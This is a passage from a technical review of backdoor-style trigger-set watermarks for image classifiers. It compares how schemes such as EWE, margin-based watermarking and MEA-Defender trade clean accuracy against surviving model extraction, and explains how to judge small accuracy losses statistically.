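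Adi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Each trigger came up about ten times per pass through the data, or 600 times over the 60 passes, yet clean accuracy did not fall. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, the same design lost 0.13 percentage points of clean accuracy.

The toy example suggests how this is possible. It had one spare coordinate, and a large network has an enormous number of them. The network can fit a trigger by adjusting combinations of features that matter little for ordinary pictures, while thousands of genuine examples hold the rest of the boundary in place. Learning the trigger then changes the answers only for inputs very close to it.

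*Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that when the triggers are genuine pictures with wrong labels, mislabelling $K$ of the $D$ training pictures lowers clean accuracy by about $K/D$. For 600 triggers among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, the estimated drop is 1.2 percentage points. The drop was much smaller in the paper's own experiments with ResNet-50, which has over 20 million weights. A message of 1,800 bits, which needs 600 triggers at three bits per trigger, lowered clean accuracy by about 0.16 points, roughly an eighth of the estimate. A message of 5,000 bits, which needs nearly 1,700 triggers, lowered it by only 0.43 points.

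The kind of trigger made surprisingly little difference. Stamped pictures, unmodified pictures with wrong labels and the slightly altered pictures of frontier stitching all lowered accuracy by about 0.026 points per hundred triggers. By the logic of the toy example, an unmodified photograph of a frog labelled "ship" should lower accuracy the most, because it overlaps completely with genuine frogs. Some of these values are interpolated between the message lengths Li and colleagues tested, which may hide small differences. Still, a network of this size seems able to isolate individual unmodified photographs with about as little loss of accuracy as stamped ones.

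None of those triggers came from outside the task. For comparison, *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) mixed CIFAR training data with randomly labelled pictures from a large unrelated collection, after removing any that belonged to CIFAR's classes. As the number of outside pictures grew, their wrong labels gradually became harmless and eventually improved accuracy. Wrong labels on pictures of the real classes consistently reduced accuracy.

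This only partly supports choosing triggers from outside the task. The paper's explanation is that a network of fixed capacity takes longer to memorise a larger dataset, so a very large collection of outside pictures hinders memorisation. A watermark doesn't get this benefit, because it uses perhaps a hundred pictures and repeats them until the network has memorised them all.

"Benign" also refers only to accuracy on ordinary test images. The network still contains the exceptions, and attackers can search for inputs that activate them.

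### When the damage becomes visible

The number of triggers matters more for some classifiers than for others. Li and Wang increased it from 50 to 1,000 on four datasets, and the damage grew fastest on MNIST and on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. Their MNIST classifier was LeNet, an early network with tens of thousands of weights rather than millions, so a lack of spare capacity is a plausible cause. Capacity can't explain the Caltech101 result, because they used the same large ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Caltech101 has only about 9,000 pictures, and many of its classes have fewer than a hundred, so perhaps there were too few genuine examples to keep the decision boundary from shifting.

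Training on the triggers too often can do as much harm as using too many of them. Zhu and colleagues took unmodified CIFAR-100 pictures from one class, relabelled them as another, and trained the network on them after every ordinary batch. In the extreme case, the network mislabelled every picture of the first class because it had learned a rule for the whole class rather than a set of exceptions. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because each class makes up 1% of the test set. Training on the triggers less often restored much of the class's accuracy, but the watermark then survived copying less well. For that reason, some schemes accept or even seek a distorted decision boundary.

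Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe how the same conflict affects the triggers. In their scheme, the owner reads the mark from the network's internal signals, which requires access to the weights, but the training problem is similar. When the triggers are training pictures, the network has to represent a few members of a class unusually and the rest normally. If the triggers are 1% of the data, training mostly favours the other 99%, and fine-tuning tends to pull the triggers back to their class. Bellafqira and Coatrieux therefore use random noise images from a separate distribution as triggers, so the network doesn't have to represent any genuine member of a class unusually.

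The training procedure affects accuracy even when the number of triggers is fixed. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) compared five ways of embedding 200 triggers. All preserved accuracy well except ROWBACK, which trains the network layer by layer, and EWE, which trains it to represent triggers and genuine pictures similarly. The toy model would predict EWE's loss of accuracy, because the method increases the overlap between triggers and genuine pictures.

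### Sharing a batch with genuine pictures

Triggers can also affect genuine pictures without changing any weights, through batch normalisation. Networks train on small batches of pictures. At many layers, batch normalisation subtracts each internal signal's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the signals on a similar scale. The signal for a photograph of a dog therefore depends partly on the other pictures in the batch. The network also keeps running averages of these statistics during training and uses them once it is in service.

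Suppose a signal's average over the triggers is five standard deviations from its average over the genuine pictures, and its spread is the same for both. Adding two triggers to 100 genuine pictures then shifts the signal's batch average by about a tenth of a standard deviation and increases its standard deviation by 22%. Adding eight triggers shifts the average by more than a third of a standard deviation and increases the standard deviation by 65%.

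Adi and colleagues tried two, four and eight triggers per batch and got the best results with two. They suspected that batch normalisation explained the difference. Their test can't show whether they were right, because using eight triggers per batch instead of two also repeats each trigger four times as often.

If triggers and genuine pictures always share batches, the network can adapt to the shifted statistics during training, because those used after deployment will be similar. Separate batches are riskier because genuine pictures are then normalised by their own statistics during training, but by running averages that include the triggers after deployment.

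Gan and colleagues found that ordinary pictures and pictures stamped with the word "TEST" produced clearly different statistics in the ninth layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. To address this, they normalise the triggers with the averages and standard deviations of a batch of ordinary pictures. With standard watermark training, this changed clean accuracy from 93.86% to 93.94%, a difference too small to mean much. Combined with their method for making watermarks durable, it changed clean accuracy from 93.31% to 93.42% and reduced the average drop in trigger accuracy under six removal attacks from 82 percentage points to 10.

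For stamped pictures, normalisation seems to matter far more for keeping the watermark than for protecting genuine inputs. Abstract pictures or pure noise could shift the normalisation statistics more than a small stamp does.

Most training programs use data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or recolours each picture so that the network learns to ignore such changes. If the triggers are augmented too, the network learns to give the assigned label to many variations of each one, which enlarges the region of inputs around the trigger that receive that label. This is riskiest when the triggers are mislabelled genuine photographs, since other genuine inputs lie close to them. Zhu and colleagues vary the augmentation of their triggers from batch to batch, but those triggers have correct labels, so enlarging the region does no harm.

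## Why watermarks that survive copying tend to cost more

A large network can learn its triggers as isolated exceptions, so they usually do little harm to genuine inputs. Isolated exceptions are also easy to lose in model extraction, because the thief trains a new network on the original's answers to ordinary queries, which don't include the triggers. In *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) report a CIFAR-10 network that gave every trigger its assigned label. A copy trained on its answers classified 90.6% of ordinary pictures correctly but gave none of the triggers their assigned labels.

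Those triggers were CIFAR-10 photographs with random wrong labels, and the watermark did not survive copying even though they looked like genuine data. A copy can learn a trigger's label only if the watermark also affects the original model's answers to some of the pictures the thief sends. Paying customers send the same kinds of pictures, so they get the altered answers too.

### What ordinary queries reveal

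The three-dimensional classifier from the previous section illustrates the conflict. Its genuine inputs and the thief's queries all have a third coordinate of zero. If the thief builds a copy by adding up the labelled queries in each class, the copy's class sums also have a third coordinate of zero, so the copy classifies a trigger using only its first two coordinates.

The trigger (0, 0, 1) barely moved the owner's boundary, but its first two coordinates are zero, so the copy scores it zero for both classes and the owner gains no evidence. The trigger (0, 0.6, 0.8) points at 90 degrees in those coordinates, in the middle of class B. For the copy to label it A, the owner's boundary would have to move past 90 degrees, which would mislabel half of B's genuine inputs. Adding the trigger 76 times moved the boundary only to 51.3 degrees. This mislabeled 7% of B's inputs, and the copy still did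 not label the trigger A.

A deep network could relabel only a small patch of B around 90 degrees, but the patch would still have to be large enough for some of the thief's queries to fall inside it.

Sharing parts of the network with the main task is not enough either, as Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show with a tiny network. Its inputs are two numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 if they add up to more than 1. The watermark is the answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$. With $R(z) = \max(0, z)$, the network answers 1 if

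$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1 > 0.$$

For genuine inputs, the left side is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct for the task. At $x_2 = -1$ it equals $x_1$, so the model outputs 1. Both the task and the watermark depend on the term $R(x_2+2)$. A copy trained on genuine inputs learned $0.96x_1 + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$, which is almost the same as the original on those inputs. At $x_2 = -1$ it is never above $-0.04$, so the copy outputs 0.

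Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, make a general argument against out-of-distribution triggers. They use mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ helps to predict $B$. Let $s$ be the network's internal representation of its input, $X$ a genuine input with label $Y$, and $X_w$ a trigger with assigned label $Y_w$. If triggers and genuine inputs never coincide, some representation maximizes $I(s(X);Y)$ while $I(s(X_w);Y_w) = 0$. One way to build it is to keep the best representation of genuine inputs and send every trigger to the same point, which makes the triggers indistinguishable without changing anything for genuine inputs.

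A thief's copy can therefore lose the watermark without losing accuracy, at least in principle. The argument doesn't establish that ordinary training will find a representation that allows this. Taken literally, it also applies to watermarks that use photographs with a stamp no genuine picture has, yet some of those watermarks survive copying.

### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, some of which had a white square in one corner and a wrong label. Digits with the square activated different neurons from digits without it. Their method, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), trains the network to represent both kinds of image similarly, so that a copy of the network can't easily learn one kind without the other.

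The owner stamps pictures from one class and relabels them as a target class. For example, stamped 1s might become "9". The soft nearest neighbour loss then measures how well the network separates the stamped 1s from genuine 9s. For $N$ representations $x_i$, each in a group $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

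The fraction is the share of a point's neighbours that belong to its own group, with near neighbours counting far more than distant ones. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Take $T=1$ and a stamped 1 with two neighbours: another stamped 1 at squared distance 1 and a genuine 9 at squared distance 9. The fraction is 0.9997, which adds almost nothing to the loss. If the 9 moves in to squared distance 1, the fraction drops to one half and the contribution rises to 0.69. High values therefore mean that the groups are mixed, and EWE rewards mixing by subtracting the term from the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$:

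$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}_l.$$

The sum runs over the layers $l$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the entanglement. The extra term applies only to batches of triggers and target-class pictures, which alternate with runs of ordinary batches.

A stamped 1 and an unstamped 1 are almost the same picture, but the network has to represent the first like a 9 and still recognise the second as a 1. Jia and colleagues warn that too large a $\kappa$ can make the network misclassify genuine pictures of both classes. The problem was worse in ResNets, so for those they used triggers from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which did less harm when entangled. The network can represent such triggers much like genuine data even though they look nothing like it.

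Across six combinations of network and dataset, copies gave the assigned label to an average of 38% of EWE's triggers, compared with 6% for ordinary embedding, after subtracting the rate for unmarked networks. EWE reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points. When Jia and colleagues varied the settings at random on Fashion-MNIST, the more accurate networks had weaker watermarks. On a speech dataset, most settings did poorly, but a few gave a durable watermark with little loss of accuracy.

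### Margin-based watermarking

Kim and colleagues keep mislabelled photographs as triggers and enlarge the region around each one. With $D_b$ for the ordinary training data, $D_q$ for the triggers and $h_\theta$ for the network, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; D_b) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,y')\in D_q}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y'\big).$$

For each trigger $x$ with assigned label $y'$, the program searches for the small change $\delta$ that moves the network's output furthest from $y'$. It then trains the network to still output $y'$ for the altered image, which is adversarial training applied only to the triggers. In the main experiments, the search took five steps and could change each pixel value by at most 5 out of 255.

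Two photographs of the same object usually differ by more than that, so hardly any genuine pictures should fall inside the enlarged region. The harm probably comes from changes to the network's internal representation. In a small synthetic example, Kim and colleagues found that margin training moved the trigger to sit among the genuine examples of its assigned class. If the trigger is a frog labelled "ship", the changes that move it towards ships are likely to move some other frogs too.

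On CIFAR-10, copies matched 82% of the triggers when the thief received a probability for every class, and 51% when the thief received only labels. The probabilities evidently carry part of the watermark, since they can shift without changing the top answer. When the thief also trained on slightly altered pictures to copy the decision boundary more precisely, the copy matched 98% of the triggers. The copies were about 91% to 93% accurate, compared with 88% for the original, so the loss of accuracy mostly affected the owner's customers rather than the thief.

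Enlarging the margin or raising $\lambda$ generally made the watermark survive better but lowered the accuracy of the owner's model. Clean accuracy also depended on the triggers, falling to 79% when they were averages of two photographs and to 45% when they were averages of five. Kim and colleagues attribute this to stronger false correlations, since a blend of five photographs shares features with many more genuine pictures.

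### MEA-Defender

The third design also mixes photographs, but in a way meant to avoid errors for ordinary users. In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) decided against simply relabelling genuine pictures because customers' own pictures might then get the wrong label. Instead, they crop a picture from one class, paste it onto a picture from another and give the result a third label. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a combined airplane and automobile was labelled "bird". A thief's queries contain plenty of airplanes and automobiles, but customers seldom send the two combined in this way.

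Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{utility} + \alpha_2 L_{wm} + \alpha_3 L_{eva}, \qquad L_{wm} = \beta_1 L_{com} + \beta_2 L_{ver}.$$

$L_{utility}$ is the ordinary loss on genuine pictures, and $L_{ver}$ penalises any answer other than "bird" for the combined pictures. $L_{com}$ keeps the network's output $f$ for a combined picture $x_{wm}$ close to its outputs for genuine pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$ of the two source classes:

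$$L_{com} = KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_i)\big) + KL\big(f(x_{wm}), f(x_j)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL$, is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart.

$L_{com}$ and $L_{ver}$ conflict because the output for a combined picture has to resemble the outputs for airplanes and automobiles, but its label has to be "bird". Suppose the network gives a combined picture probabilities of 0.3 for airplane, 0.3 for automobile and 0.4 for bird. If it gives a genuine airplane 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first $KL$ term is 2.14. If it gives the airplane 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, the term falls to 0.19. The airplane is still classified correctly, but by a much smaller margin, and an unusual airplane might be misclassified. $L_{utility}$ counteracts this, because the same change raises the loss on the first airplane from 0.02 to 0.51. Lv and colleagues found that fixed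 weights did not balance the losses well, so they used an algorithm that resets the weights during training.

The evasion loss, $L_{eva}$, trains the network to answer "airplane" or "automobile" for images that combine the two in other ways. It is meant to hide the watermark from attackers, but it should also improve specificity. For example, the network should be less likely to label a photograph of a car parked in front of a plane as "bird".

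The watermark survived copying well. Under three extraction attacks on CIFAR-10, copies labelled 84% to 98% of the combined pictures "bird", far above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require as proof. One copy, made with photographs from an unrelated collection, was only 22.5% accurate but still labelled 65% of the combined pictures "bird". Either the watermark had spread widely through the network's outputs, or this inaccurate copy labelled pictures "bird" too often.

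### Surviving by destroying a class

Zhu and colleagues showed that the usual tests reveal little about how much accuracy on genuine inputs is lost when a watermark is made to survive copying. In the extreme case of their CIFAR-100 experiment, described earlier, the network mislabelled one whole class. This error, which they call a "trivial watermark", survived copying almost perfectly. The thief's queries included genuine pictures of that class, and the owner's network labelled them wrongly, so the copy learned the error without receiving a trigger.

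CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test pictures, 100 in each class. If a network that is 80% accurate in every class starts getting every picture in one class wrong, its correct answers fall from 8,000 to 7,920 and its overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.2%. For someone whose pictures all come from that class, accuracy falls from 80% to zero.

Predictions of the class that supplies the wrong label also become less reliable. Suppose the network used to give that label to 100 test pictures, 80 of them correctly. If it now gives the label to nearly 200 pictures, still with 80 correct, only about 40% of those predictions are right.

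Wrong answers to genuine pictures also help the more elaborate watermarks survive copying. A normally trained ResNet-18 classifies nearly all its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, but Zhu and colleagues measured 88.5% accuracy on them with margin-based watermarking and 95.3% with MEA-Defender. When they removed every misclassified picture from the thief's queries and made the copies again, the share of triggers that survived fell from 79% to 53% for the margin-based watermark and from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender, about the level Lv and colleagues require as proof. Much of the watermarks' survival, though not all of it, therefore depended on these wrong answers.

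Hu and colleagues ran a comparable test on CIFAR-10, using 250 rotated pictures of one class as triggers. When all the triggers had the same wrong label, clean accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. The triggers' original class is one of ten, so it can account for at most 10 of those points, and accuracy must also have fallen on other classes. A copy of the network still gave the assigned label to 47% of the triggers. With random labels, clean accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but the copy matched the assigned labels on 13% of the triggers, not far above the 9% for an unmarked network.

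### How far the durability holds up

Other researchers have tested the three designs on CIFAR-10, and their results differ widely. The table gives the share of triggers that survived copying, including figures from *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

| Design | Designers' own tests | Zhu and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 19% | 41% | over 99% |
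| Margin-based | 51–82% | 79% | 10% |
| MEA-Defender | 84–98% | 88% | 99% |

Only MEA-Defender is consistently durable. A large loss of clean accuracy does not guarantee durability. The owner's network with the margin-based watermark lost nearly 20 percentage points of clean accuracy, yet the watermark's 10% rate is the same as for unmarked networks. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy loss to the method working poorly with data augmentation.

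*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* compared triggers made from pictures with added noise, photographs of house numbers, pictures with overlaid text, and adversarial examples. Each trigger set had 200 pictures. In the copying tests, every trigger picture was labelled "airplane" and the thief saw only labels. Copies of EWE networks matched the assigned label on 65.5% of the noisy pictures, 69% of the house numbers and 65% of the adversarial examples. Most of the other embedding methods also kept an acceptable match rate for house numbers.

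Triggers from outside the task are therefore not always lost. Two hundred pictures of one kind with one label may teach the network a general rule, which is harder to lose than 200 separate exceptions. Some of the matches may also be luck, because a network can put most unfamiliar pictures into one class, and that class could be "airplane" here.

When fine-tuning had weakened a watermark, further training on the owner's original pictures, without any triggers, often restored it. Watermarks with house numbers as triggers also recovered best, and those with overlaid text recovered least. This fits the earlier account of shared weights. House numbers share few features with genuine pictures, so training on genuine pictures should change little in the weights that the house-number watermark depends on. The same retraining had no effect on the watermark in extracted copies, whose weights had developed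 separately from the owner's. No embedding method was consistently the most durable under fine-tuning across trigger types and settings.

An owner who gives up accuracy to embed an entangled watermark can still lose the watermark. In late 2025, Xiao and colleagues reported a removal method that cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.79 percentage points. EWE's fell from 99.9% to 3.8%, while the network's clean accuracy fell by only about half a point.

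### Whether the trade-off is proved

The trade-off is an observed tendency, and no theorem shows that a watermark that survives copying must lower clean accuracy by any particular amount. Kim and colleagues call the trade-off "inevitable" because the trigger labels contradict the training data, but support this with experiments and an informal argument.

Hu and colleagues do prove a limit for pictures that have both a true label $Y_{sem}$ and an independently chosen watermark label $Y_w$. If the network has $C$ classes and its answer is $\hat{Y}$, then

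$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{sem}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{sem}).$$

A label chosen from ten classes can carry at most 3.32 bits of information. A network that is 95% accurate, with its errors spread evenly over the other classes, uses 2.88 of those bits for the true label, which leaves 0.44 for the watermark, while a perfectly accurate network leaves none.

The inequality limits accuracy only on the triggers, since the network can't label the same picture both "frog" and "ship". A network could give 100 triggers their assigned labels and classify the other 49,900 pictures in a set of 50,000 correctly, for a loss of 0.2 percentage points. The larger losses appear when the owner makes the triggers survive copying, which the inequality doesn't cover.

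Suppose a thief copies a watermarked network by training on only the labels it returns, and the network labels every query exactly as some unmarked network would. The thief then has the same training data as someone copying the unmarked network, so the copy can contain no evidence of the watermark. To survive this kind of copying, a watermark must therefore make the network disagree with unmarked networks on some queries. The disagreement may be small, and it need not consist of errors, because the watermarked network can be right where others are wrong. Zhu and colleagues' watermark, whose triggers have correct labels, relies on this.

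The drop in accuracy also depends on how the owner creates the entanglement. Xiao and colleagues compared two methods using the same kind of trigger. The soft nearest neighbour loss lowered clean accuracy by more than three points, and 73% of the triggers survived copying. A loss that directly aligned the average representations of triggers and genuine pictures produced slightly more entanglement and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, and 92% of the triggers survived. Hu and colleagues avoid the limit on single labels by reading the watermark from the probabilities of several classes. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points in their tests on six datasets, but it works only if the suspect's service returns those probabilities.

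## Measured losses of accuracy and what the average hides

Most trigger-set watermarks lower clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, though some that survive copying lower it by five points or far more. These figures are averages over a test set, so a small loss can hide changed labels on a much larger number of genuine inputs.

### Clean accuracy with and without a watermark

In the broadest recent comparison, Qiu and colleagues embedded watermarks using ten existing schemes, with 100 triggers for each. They used VGG16 for CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and EfficientNet-B3 for TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. All the networks trained for 100 passes through the data with the same batch size and learning rate, and all learned every trigger.

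Xiao and colleagues tested fewer schemes but averaged five training runs for each. Two older studies also found small losses. Adi and colleagues reported them in 2018 with abstract pictures as triggers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven schemes in networks for five datasets.

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with the change from the unmarked network in brackets. If the first column is blank, the row is from the same study as the row above.

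| Study | Watermark | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | None | 93.16 | 75.87 | 53.90 |
| | Entangled (EWE) | 93.10 (−0.06) | 74.19 (−1.68) | 54.08 (+0.18) |
| | Exponential weighting | 92.92 (−0.24) | 75.22 (−0.65) | 53.53 (−0.37) |
| | Stamped word | 92.86 (−0.30) | 74.32 (−1.55) | 53.06 (−0.84) |
| | Frontier stitching | 92.80 (−0.36) | 75.62 (−0.25) | 53.61 (−0.29) |
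| | Faint pixel key | 92.78 (−0.38) | 75.11 (−0.76) | 53.50 (−0.40) |
| | Abstract pictures | 92.51 (−0.65) | 75.70 (−0.17) | 53.51 (−0.39) |
| | Added noise | 92.42 (−0.74) | 73.85 (−2.02) | 52.06 (−1.84) |
| | Unrelated pictures | 92.42 (−0.74) | 73.85 (−2.02) | 53.69 (−0.21) |
| | Invisible stamp | 92.34 (−0.82) | 75.35 (−0.52) | 51.96 (−1.94) |
| | Margin-based | 87.74 (−5.42) | 70.36 (−5.51) | 19.39 (−34.51) |
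| Xiao and colleagues | None | 93.55 | – | – |
| | Entangled (EWE) | 91.98 (−1.57) | – | – |
| | MEA-Defender | 85.93 (−7.62) | – | – |
| | Margin-based | 73.77 (−19.78) | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues | None | 92.97 | 72.37 | 77.90 |
| | Abstract pictures | 92.93 (−0.04) | 72.46 (+0.09) | 78.08 (+0.18) |
| | Unrelated pictures | 92.91 (−0.06) | 72.51 (+0.14) | 78.49 (+0.59) |
| | Frontier stitching | 91.79 (−1.18) | 71.78 (−0.59) | 77.76 (−0.14) |
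| Adi and colleagues | None | 93.42 | 74.01 | – |
| | Abstract pictures | 93.81 (+0.39) | 73.67 (−0.34) | – |

In the 2026 comparison, nine of the ten schemes lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results don't support a ranking of trigger types, because abstract pictures caused a larger loss than a stamped word on CIFAR-10 but the smallest loss of all on CIFAR-100. The figures for added noise and unrelated pictures are identical to the second decimal on both CIFAR datasets, which suggests a copying error in at least one of those rows.

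The margin-based watermark is the exception on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, the marked network recognised all 100 triggers but misclassified four out of five ordinary pictures. The scheme was developed on smaller problems, and its settings may not carry over to this network and dataset. Testing it only on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by five points, would not have revealed a loss this large.

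Lee and colleagues watermarked 55 networks, of which 34 lost accuracy and 21 gained. Only one lost more than four points, a CIFAR-100 network that lost 4.87 points with the "passport" scheme. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found losses of about one point for nearly all of their eleven schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but DeepSigns lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than three points.

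### Why tests of the same scheme disagree

Entangled watermarks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.06 percentage points in a study by Qiu and colleagues and by 1.57 points in one by Xiao and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is the number of triggers. Qiu and colleagues used 100, while Xiao and colleagues used 2,500, or 5% of the training data. The second network therefore had to represent 25 times as many wrongly labelled pictures in the same way as genuine ones.

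The networks also differed. For CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues used a VGG16 and Xiao and colleagues used a ResNet-18. The designers of entangled watermarks had already found that ResNets lose more accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the entangled watermark reduced accuracy by 1.68 points. This is consistent with the earlier finding, although the dataset had also changed.

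In a third result, from tests by Lee and colleagues, entangled watermarks instead raised clean accuracy on all five datasets, by 3.08 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.33 on CIFAR-100. This is probably because the unmarked networks used for comparison were poorly trained. Lee and colleagues tested this scheme with its designers' own code and a different network, and the unmarked versions reached only 90.02% on CIFAR-10 and 67.12% on CIFAR-100. The unmarked networks they used for most other schemes reached 92.97% and 72.37%. The marked CIFAR-10 network had also learned only 15.54% of its triggers, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a working watermark affects genuine inputs.

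The margin-based scheme lowered accuracy by 5.42 points with a hundred triggers and by 19.78 points with ten, so the number of triggers can't explain the gap. One of Xiao and colleagues' removal attacks supports their explanation, which is that the scheme works poorly with data augmentation. When they fine-tuned the marked network on a small set of pictures with augmentation switched back on, accuracy rose from 73.77% to 82.50%. Erasing the watermark is unlikely to account for this gain by itself, since another attack, Neural Cleanse, also erased it but left accuracy at 71.31%.

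A fair test of that explanation would include an unmarked network trained without augmentation. If that network scored 80%, for example, about 13.5 of the 19.78 points would come from the missing augmentation and about 6 from the triggers. If the scheme works only without augmentation, the owner loses all 19.78 points whatever the cause, but a designer would know which problem to solve.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes with only 9,469 training pictures. MEA-Defender's loss grew from 7.62 points to 13.76. Xiao and colleagues' own scheme, which gives pictures from several outside classes a single label, lost 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.70 on ImageNette. They attribute the increase to the higher resolution. But the triggers also made up 1.5% of the ImageNette training data,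 compared with 0.3% on CIFAR-10, and either difference could be responsible.

### How much of a small loss could be chance

A test set is a sample of the pictures a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For a network with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ test pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0026,$$

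or about 0.25 percentage points. A measured 93% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 92.5% to 93.5%. On ImageNette, which has 3,925 test pictures, the standard error at 88% is about twice as large.

Training adds a second source of chance. A random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures, so running the same program with different seeds produces different networks. In five runs by Xiao and colleagues, the accuracy of unmarked CIFAR-10 networks differed from its average by up to 0.19 points. The main comparison by Qiu and colleagues gives one figure per scheme, without a range. If they trained the networks again, a difference such as 0.24 versus 0.38 points lost could easily reverse.

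Still, the small losses in that comparison are probably not all due to chance. Excluding the margin-based scheme and counting the duplicated figures once leaves eight marked networks on each CIFAR dataset. The unmarked network was more accurate than all eight on both datasets. If the watermarks had no effect, the chance of that would be about one in nine on each dataset and about one in 81 on both. However, every loss is measured against a single run of the unmarked network. If that run was 0.2 points better than usual, every loss in the column is 0.2 points too large.

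The 2018 results from Adi and colleagues show the same uncertainty. On ImageNet, their marked network's top-1 accuracy was 0.13 points lower than the unmarked network's, but its top-5 accuracy was 0.10 points higher. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.39 points when they trained the network with the triggers from the start and by 0.23 points when they added the triggers to a trained network. Learning random labels for abstract pictures should not help a network classify CIFAR-10 images, so these gains roughly indicate how large a chance difference can be.

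### Errors that cancel out

Suppose an owner tests an unmarked network and a marked one on the same 10,000 genuine pictures, with these invented results:

| | Marked network right | Marked network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked network right | 9,135 | 165 |
| Unmarked network wrong | 135 | 565 |

Accuracy falls from 93.00% to 92.70%, the same 0.30-point loss that Qiu and colleagues measured for the stamped word. Yet the marked network misclassifies 165 of the pictures that the unmarked one classified correctly, or one in 56. The average hides most of these errors because the marked network also correctly classifies 135 pictures that the unmarked one got wrong.

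Both networks answered the same pictures, so the owner can use a paired test, which ignores the 9,700 pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. If the networks were equally accurate, each of the other 300 pictures would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other. The number of new errors would then average 150, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{300}/2 \approx 8.7$. For $b$ new errors and $c$ corrections, the distance from that average in standard deviations is

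$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{165-135}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 1.73.$$

A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the loss isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. This calculation, called McNemar's test, checks whether the two networks differ in accuracy, not whether they give the same answers. With 165 new errors and 165 corrections, $z$ would be exactly zero, but the 165 users would still have wrong labels.

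Published averages don't contain enough information for a paired test. In the 2026 comparison, a trigger set of abstract pictures raised the number of CIFAR-10 errors from 684 to 749. If the marked network repeated all 684 old errors and added 65 new ones, $z$ is 8.1 and the loss is clearly not due to chance. If the two networks had no errors in common, $z$ is 1.7. The actual value must lie between these, and the researchers could find it by comparing the two networks' predictions on each image.

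The disagreement rate also includes pictures to which the two networks give different wrong labels. Suppose 60 of the 565 pictures in the last cell of the table are of this kind. The disagreement rate is then $(165+135+60)/10{,}000 = 3.6\%$, twelve times the loss of accuracy. The extra 60 can matter to a user. If a sorting program mistakes a cat for a dog, the picture still ends up among the pets, but if it mistakes the cat for a truck, the picture is much harder to find.

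Xiao and colleagues measured how often stolen copies disagreed with the original network, to judge how faithful the copies were. One copy of their entangled network was 89.15% accurate, against 91.98% for the original, a gap of 2.83 points. The two gave different labels on 8.48% of the test pictures, three times the gap. The copy learned from different data, so this figure doesn't measure the watermark's effect. The same calculation on a marked and an unmarked network would show how often their labels differ.

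Averages became the norm partly because a network that learns its watermark during training has no earlier version to compare it with. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, contrast this with a photograph, which can be compared before and after marking, and explain that researchers therefore judge the damage by how well the network performs. The lack of an earlier version is a good reason not to compare weights but a weaker reason not to compare labels, because measuring lost accuracy already requires an unmarked network, which can label the same test pictures. When the owner adds a watermark to a finished network, the earlier version does exist.

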